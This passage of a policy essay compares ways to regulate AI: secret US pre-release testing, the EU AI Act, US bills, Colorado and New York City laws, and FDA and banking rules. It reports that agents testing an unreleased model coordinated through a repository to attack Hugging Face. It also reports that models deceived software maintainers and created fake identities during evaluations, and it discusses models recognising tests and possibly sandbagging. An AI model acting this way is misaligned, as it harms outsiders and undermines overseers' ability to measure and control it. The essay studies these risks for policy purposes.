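Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The officials presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that they did not intend to publish it.

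Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. Under the framework, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of access and limits on which employees could use it.

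This description adds two conditions that do not measure danger. "State-of-the-art" depends on other models, so a model could stop qualifying because a competitor released a better one. "Closed-source" depends on how the developer distributes the model. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release.

One defence of the exclusion is that a voluntary American process has little influence over Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the process "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But some American developers of open models might be willing to take part, and Nolan reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit them.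 Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages that month, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

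The government has continued to review new models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the government had examined GPT-6 Astra and requested no changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). OpenAI released Astra broadly even though its safety report (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous skills.

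Several explanations could reconcile the two assessments. The NSA may have a higher threshold than OpenAI, or it may have designated Astra and judged OpenAI's safeguards sufficient. Without a published threshold or decision, the companies and hospitals that might face an attack cannot tell which explanation is correct.

### Designation under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, the Commission can bring an individual model under stricter rules by designating it as a model with systemic risk. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which cover much more than test results.

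| Subject | Criteria in Annex XIII |
|---|---|
| How the developer built the model | Number of parameters; quality or size of the training data; training compute, or estimates based on cost, time or energy use |
| What the model can do | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences; benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and access to tools |
| How widely people use it | Reach among businesses; number of registered end users |

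The annex's one numerical threshold is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Once a developer has made a model available to at least that many, the model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market. This does not automatically bring it under the stricter rules, because the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

The number of users measures exposure rather than capability. A mediocre model that ranks job applicants for 12,000 employers could repeat the same mistake at all of them, even though it would be useless for attacking a power station. Counting users lets the Commission consider harm that a hacking test would miss. It also makes the outcome hard to predict, because the annex does not specify how much weight each criterion should have. A developer whose model has few users but does very well on a cyber benchmark can't tell from the annex whether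 the Commission will act.

That developer would still have more protection than an American one. It can read the criteria, challenge a designation in court and, after six months, ask the Commission to reassess the model if there are new reasons. However, The Next Web notes that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The American review can happen earlier, but only if the developer cooperates.

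The Commission may never have designated a model. Some online summaries of the Act say that it has, but they cite no decision. The claim may come from confusing designation with the Act's presumption about models above its compute threshold, which does not require a Commission decision on each model. The Act obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so any designation should appear there.

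### Tests in three federal bills

Three bills in the US Congress would make evaluations compulsory. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who does the testing and what a developer needs before release.

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | What the government could require |
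|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the regulator adjust that threshold (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Only the largest developers had to hire independent verifiers, which the government would license. Compute determined which models the bill covered, and evaluations came afterwards, which is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

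The MONITOR Act would go much further by requiring approval for each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would at least give that approach a basis in law, which critics of the unpublished framework say it lacks.

The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally and before release. It would also let the regulator make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such limits could catch a sudden jump in capability before the model crossed any fixed threshold, but officials would need comparable tests at regular intervals during development. Most of the bill's measures would not apply for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Open models trail the leading closed ones in cyber capabilities by much less than 18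 months, so capabilities that are rare when Congress passes the bill could be widely available before most of it takes effect.

### When to test

A capability trigger cannot apply until a model is at least partly trained and can be tested, and it applies even later if officials see only the finished model. Axios reported that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

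By then the developer may have been using the model for months. OpenAI researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the repository as a message board to share partial exploits and divide up the work, according to a conference account summarised by Nolan. A review in the last month before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm.

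A better schedule would start during training and include a full evaluation before employees use the model for their own work. Developers would have to repeat the tests after further post-training or when they gave the model new tools. Testing every minor update would be expensive, so a regulator might require a short set of tests for small changes and the full set only if the short one showed an increase in capability.

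### What a test can miss

A successful attack in a test proves that a model can carry it out. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

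If a model can break into a certain kind of server in 1% of attempts, testers who try ten times have about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. They would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance. A criminal who made 1,000 attempts would be almost certain to get in at least once, so a skill that looks absent in a short test may still be useful to an attacker.

Regulators can allow for improvements after release with a safety margin. Suppose a rule is meant to cover models that can break into 20 of 40 practice networks, and better instructions and tools have typically added up to six networks to earlier models' scores after release. The regulator could apply the rule to any model that breaks into 14. Some of the extra models would never have reached 20, but their developers would still have to follow the rule. That is easier to justify if the rule requires more testing than if it stops a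 release. Regulators also need to revise the margin regularly, because new tools may raise scores by more than past ones did.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it follows instructions when it could cheat. The figure does not show that the model was certain it was in a test, that it changed its behaviour as a result, or that it hid any skills.

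The result is still a warning for capability triggers, because a model that recognised a hacking test and had some reason to stay below the threshold could deliberately do badly. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, or fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its score rises sharply. Neither method can rule out a hidden skill, which is another reason to keep testing and monitoring after release.

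Realistic tests carry risks of their own. According to Nolan's summary of a public account by the UK institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceiving people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards.

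Those conditions help testers see what a model could do for an attacker, but they also expose outsiders to the model. A sealed practice network is safer but may make the model look less capable. The institute is building network controls and real-time monitoring. A law that requires capability tests should also require such precautions, because the tests may otherwise cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

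### Secret thresholds

The US government has reasons to keep parts of its benchmark secret. Developers could train a model on published questions to make it look safer or more impressive than it is, and detailed attack tasks might help criminals. But the order makes it hard for companies to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria.

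Developers can ask the government about a model while they are still working on it, which helps the companies already in contact with officials. A start-up outside the White House briefings has less information, and may have promised customers a release date before it learns that officials would like a month with the model. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate because, as Ropes & Gray notes, giving a model to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in their home countries.

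The government could avoid most of this uncertainty without declassifying the individual test tasks. It could describe the threshold in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and publish deadlines for its decisions and a way to appeal. Some companies would still be unsure about borderline models, but most would know whether to expect a review.

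### Who does the testing

Evaluators who depend on the developer may more easily overlook a dangerous skill. In a September letter, advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. An auditor still has a reason to please a company that can choose and replace it.

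Government evaluators can also come under pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An administration might want a favourable result for a company it supports, or an unfavourable one for a company it is fighting in court.

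Using two evaluators paid by different parties would reduce both problems, especially if each could publish its findings without the developer's consent. The evaluators will sometimes disagree. If only one gets a model to break into a network, the regulator should check that result and, if it is valid, treat the model as capable. The other evaluator may have failed only because it used worse tools or gave up too soon.

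## Rules triggered by use

Legislators usually address harms that no hacking test would reveal, such as unfair hiring, with rules based on what people use AI for, including choosing staff, lending money and marking exams. A survey by the International Center for Law & Economics found that most US state AI bills do not regulate how developers build their systems. The EU's AI Act has one of the most detailed lists of regulated uses.

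### Banned and high-risk uses in the AI Act

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses outright. For example, companies may not use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, or build facial-recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet. Some bans depend on the setting. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but a market-research firm may, subject to lighter rules. The original bans took effect in February 2025.

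Article 6 defines a larger group of uses that are legal but "high-risk". Some involve AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, where the maker's intended use also matters. The rest fall under eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Among other duties, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

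Of the four deployers in the earlier example, Annex III covers the recruiter and the hospital, because it lists filtering job applications and sorting emergency patients. It usually doesn't cover the companion chatbot or the software company's agent. The chatbot's maker still has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and in a bad enough case the chatbot could break the ban on harmful manipulation. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight areas, which don't include companionship, so classifying companion apps as high-risk would take new legislation.

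### Intended purpose and the Article 6(3) exemption

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The high-risk rules therefore cover a company that sells a CV-ranking tool but not one that sells a document summariser built on the same weights, even if a few customers use the summariser to compare candidates. A customer that turns a general product into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties.

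Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall within an Annex III area but pose no significant risk. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for unusual patterns in past decisions, and preparation for a human assessment. A program that files applications by job title would probably qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the recruiter cannot use it for a tool that scores candidates.

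Providers decide whether they qualify for the exemption, but they have to register the exempted system in an EU database. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this requirement. According to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and the Council kept it but simplified the procedure. Keeping it was sensible because companies have an interest in judging their own products harmless, and without registration the authorities would not know which judgments to check.

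### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reasons, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, are that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

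Some systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cooley adds that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type as long as the design stays materially unchanged. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch a hiring tool before December 2027 and avoid major changes to it afterwards.

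The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines when AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts. According to Orrick, a system whose failure would endanger people's health or safety still counts.

Two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to generate such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant to generate such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lacks adequate safeguards.

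The test for providers differs significantly from one based on intended purpose. The developer of an image generator can't escape the ban by advertising the tool for fashion design. Cooley's summary of the test refers to outcomes foreseeable from a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". Legislators started from a harmful use but still had to consider how the developer built the product. The result is close to the filter requirement Wang and colleagues suggested for image generators.

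### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US in 2024, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a lawsuit continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by xAI could push that date back.

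Colorado's new AI law focuses on disclosure and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the old law would have imposed on companies, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. A company must tell people that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played, and the person can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

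The law does not require the technology to use machine learning, so it could cover a hand-written formula like the one the Dutch student-finance agency used. However, it excludes technology for fraud prevention, so it might not cover a formula for choosing which students to investigate. It also excludes spreadsheets, but only if they need human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models, so even this law about decisions depends partly on the technique used.

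Exclusions can greatly change what these rules require, as in health care. The EU treats using AI to sort emergency patients as high-risk. Colorado exempts most organisations that federal health-privacy law covers, except when they use AI in employment decisions or to decide who gets financial assistance. A Colorado hospital could use the same system and have to give its patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

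Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has enforced a narrower law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law does not prohibit biased tools, but relies on applicants to avoid employers with bad results and on other laws to punish discrimination.

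Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched more widely and had found 44 reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because some had no tool to audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided such tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score a weight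 of 40%, an interview 30% and references 30%, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, it does not, although the same software still scores every CV. Colorado's definition is harder to avoid because it covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in the outcome.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The ratio is 0.8 if a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. The results may look good because employers with bad results kept them private. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for not complying at about $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more.

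New York City has done little to find violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's agency had found one. The comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

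Enforcement may improve. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research division, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. More inspectors will help catch employers that hide their tools, but not those that have adjusted the weights to stay outside the law.

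The three laws treat the four deployers very differently.

| Deployer | EU AI Act | Colorado | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Recruiter | High-risk | Covered | Covered if its ranking carries the most weight |
| (b) Hospital | High-risk | Mostly exempt | Not covered |
| (c) Companion chatbot | Must disclose that it is AI | Not covered | Not covered |
| (d) Software company's agent | Usually not high-risk | Not covered | Not covered |

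### The argument for regulating use

Many people think laws like these are the only kind that AI needs. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm occurs when someone uses a model.
2. The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.
3. A developer cannot foresee every setting.
4. The law should therefore regulate the setting and leave the model alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a careful case for the premises in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The attachment is malicious, but the model that writes the email has no access to it. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be for it to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners and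 lists of dangerous websites, should be where attackers use the model's output.

They see the same problem with biological weapons, since most questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. They limit the claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also want outsiders to test models to get early warning of what attackers can do, rather than to certify that a model is safe.

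Perault (2025) makes the political case for rules triggered by use in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture-capital firm a16z. He writes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers, and that Congress helped the internet grow without regulating its basic protocols. His main worry is that large companies can afford dozens of compliance lawyers and start-ups cannot. The firm invests in AI companies and would benefit from lighter rules for start-ups, but that doesn't make the worry wrong.

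Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with a stake in AI start-ups, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* quotes his conclusion that safety is "a property of the application". Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), warns that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for every misuse, only big businesses could afford to make them. In February 2026, the magazine IEEE Spectrum published an essay titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

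The third premise has become more persuasive as developers connect models to other software. An essay in Fortune (2026) questions whether anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the regulator certified the system. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead of a single test before release.

### Regulating a use and punishing conduct

"Regulate the use" can mean two different policies. Howard wants rules for high-risk applications such as health care and criminal justice, which is roughly what the EU has. Perault would mostly enforce existing laws against fraud, unfair trading and discrimination, whatever tool the offender used.

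Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* uses the EU's ban on inferring emotions with AI to explain the difference between rules about use and rules about conduct. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, a researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his mood. The EU's ban is a rule about use because it lets a manager judge an employee's mood from their face but forbids using AI to do it. A rule about conduct would depend on whether the manager then treated the employee unlawfully, with or without AI.

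Rules about conduct are easier to keep up to date, because a ban on fraud still applies when the technology changes. They also impose no paperwork on people who have done nothing wrong. Their weakness is that someone has to discover and prove the violation. An applicant whom a model rejected because of ethnicity may never learn that a model was involved. The Dutch students eventually got compensation under general law, but the agency had used its formula for more than a decade.

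Notices and audits can therefore make conduct laws more effective. Colorado's new law is a reasonable attempt at this. It gives rejected applicants information they could use in a claim and confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, though it no longer tells companies how to prevent discrimination. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended or advertised.

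### Undeclared uses and general assistants

A rule triggered by use works best when the user operates in the open, as an employer with an address, employees and a reputation to protect does. It works less well against fraudsters, who will not commission audits or register their phishing campaigns, and who may live in another country.

As a partial answer, Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. Misuse is easier to detect this way than by judging single requests, because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from the same account. The proposal is good, but it is not a rule about use in the ordinary sense, because the host would have to monitor everyone, including customers who use the model for homework. It would also miss criminals who download the weights, since nobody would be monitoring them.

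The phishing example has also become less typical. A model that writes one email has very little information about the plan, while an agent that chooses a target, breaks into its network and copies its files has information about nearly all of it. The agent may still be unable to tell whether the network's owner hired someone to test its security. But refusing such requests from unverified customers would burden legitimate users much less than refusing to write emails.

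General assistants create a different problem because they are intended for almost any purpose. Suppose a manager pastes 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. Colorado's rules exclude general chatbots if the provider's terms prohibit using them for consequential decisions and no "person" configures or intends the chatbot for such a decision. The manager might count as that person, in which case the employer would have to notify the applicants. The developer would owe the employer no documentation, because it never marketed the chatbot for hiring. The employer would then have to explain the decision without knowing much about how the model had reached it.

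Jeremie Harris told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that regulating a general-purpose model one use at a time is a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He meant this only for the more extreme risks and accepted that other risks need rules for particular applications. The risks of using AI in hiring are among these. A chatbot's many other uses matter little if the law can clearly set out what an employer must do when using one to choose staff.

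### Broad lists and missing uses

Rules about use can reach far more companies than rules about models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Hyperdimensional, argues that regulation based on use or risk sounds friendlier to business but "often results in a far broader regulatory scope". A few dozen models had crossed the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025, whereas almost any employer, bank or school might use a tool covered by Annex III.

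Legislators respond by exempting trivial tools. Colorado's list includes calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters, and Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act also provides exceptions. These exceptions are necessary, but each gives companies a reason to describe a product as less important than it is. A vendor might say its tool only "organises" applications, even though recruiters never read past the first page.

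The lists also miss some uses. If a developer cannot foresee every use of a model, legislators probably can't either. Annex III leaves out companion chatbots despite their popularity, and the EU banned AI-generated intimate images only after apps for making them were already widespread.

That ban also shows that the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises, because harm can depend on context even when the model is the best place to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture consented, so whether a sexual image is harmful depends on context. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make their models refuse all requests for such images. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues more generally that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment,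 so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

### Harm before release

The strongest counterexample to the premise that harm occurs in use is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI says its models carried out during a test. Stan described it as the first documented case of its kind. No recruiter, hospital or other customer had chosen a risky setting. The case also differs from that of a simple tool such as a hammer, which does not damage other people's property while its manufacturer tests it.

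A defender of use-based rules could reply that OpenAI was the user and testing was the use. But a rule for that use would have to cover how developers isolate, monitor and test unreleased models, which is the kind of rule on development that Perault opposes. Existing law would not easily cover this case. Hugging Face might sue for its losses, but computer-crime laws usually require intent, and it is hard to identify a person who intended the attack.

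Laws written for products in use may not require the developer to report such an event. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. An attack that only copied or changed data might not qualify. The Commission has tried to correct this in its guidelines, which also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. It can do so only because the Act has separate rules for models. A law that regulated only uses could not require a developer to report anything until the product was on sale.

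## Sector rules for medicine, banking and vehicles

Regulators of medicine, banking and road vehicles were deciding which software to examine long before anyone drafted a general AI law. They know these sectors well and already have powers over the companies in them. If rules about use are enough to control AI, such rules should work best in these sectors.

### When software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease usually counts. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds, including software for patient records and administration, and some programs that help clinicians make decisions.

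The FDA's guidance of January 2026, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains when decision-support software is exempt. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace that person's judgment.
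4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing patient information. People are more likely to accept a machine's advice when they have to act quickly, so the FDA does not consider clinicians able to independently review software meant for urgent decisions.

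In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) show how a small change can turn a program into a device the agency oversees.

| Outside the FDA's active oversight | Regulated as a device | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | Time to check |
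| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury | Time to check |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image | Type of input |

The programs in the first column may give a single recommendation, which strictly speaking fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate. This is a concession to industry. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

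The same weights could run a program in either column. The hospital's system for ranking emergency patients would almost certainly fail the fourth condition, since nurses would have little time to question the ranking. This is a sensible line because an error does more harm when nobody can catch it in time.

The condition is harder to apply to language models. A doctor who knows how a developer trained and tested a model still doesn't know why it recommended one drug for one patient. The FDA suggests that makers show how the software applied its logic to that patient, but a language model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A maker could formally satisfy the guidance and still leave the doctor with little to review.

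### Risk classes and planned updates

Medical devices are classed as low risk (Class I), moderate risk (Class II) or high risk (Class III). The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The maker of a Class III device generally has to provide much more evidence about the device itself.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app that contains a language model. Patients talk to the app and get instructions for adjusting their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

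The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* puts UpDoc in Class II and compares it with d-Nav, an older insulin system with the same intended use. The company submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The summary marks the clinical studies section "Not applicable". It refers to a "Conversation Service" but doesn't mention a language model.

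Keeping the model away from the dose calculation removes the most obvious danger, but others remain. If the model recorded a spoken blood-sugar reading of 118 as 180, a correctly working algorithm would still calculate the dose for 180.

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new FDA review. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these reviews. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Later changes that fit the plan need no new submission, as the FDA explained in UpDoc's clearance letter. The agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. It issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

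UpDoc's plan lets the company add insulin products, languages and ways of entering data. Each change must pass every automated test and leave the dosing logic unchanged. The plan does not include switching to a different language model, understandably, because the company would have to specify in advance how a model that may not yet exist should behave.

### Medical products built on general-purpose models

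In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes its basic principle that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The discussion paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's paper also leaves open which generative products count as devices.

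The FDA is considering judging risk by what the software does and how serious a wrong answer would be. Software may give general information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. Advice on a poison-ivy rash would rank low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, even though both only provide information. A maker could not lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor". Reviewers would also consider how a long conversation might drift from general facts into instructions.

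The FDA would examine the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Because nobody can test every question a patient might ask, the agency draws on the way medicine examines doctors. A product would first take benchmark tests, including whether it recognises emergencies and stays within its role. It would then face more realistic trials, such as running unseen alongside normal care so that researchers could compare its answers with what clinicians did.

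The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version of a product that will soon change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, replies that the monitoring might require new legal powers and that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. The trade seems reasonable for a product that explains rashes, but if a product starts stroke treatment on its own, the first failures found by monitoring could be deaths.

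Device makers often know little about the model they have built on. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file" covering the model's architecture, training data, known failures and promises to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a master file would not clear the model for any medical use, so each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. It received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

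### Materiality in banking

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, its guidance on the risks of models, meaning quantitative methods for producing estimates such as the likelihood that a borrower will default. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal banking agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

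Under the new guidance, how closely a bank should examine a model depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, for example the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which increases with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it.

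Suppose a bank uses one forecasting method to plan branch staffing and to estimate losses on $20 billion of mortgages. For staffing, the bank might only need to list the model and check occasionally that its use had not become more important. For the mortgages, it should have independent experts challenge the model's assumptions and compare its forecasts with actual losses. Bank supervisors also warn that an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, and that similar models can carry different risks at different banks.

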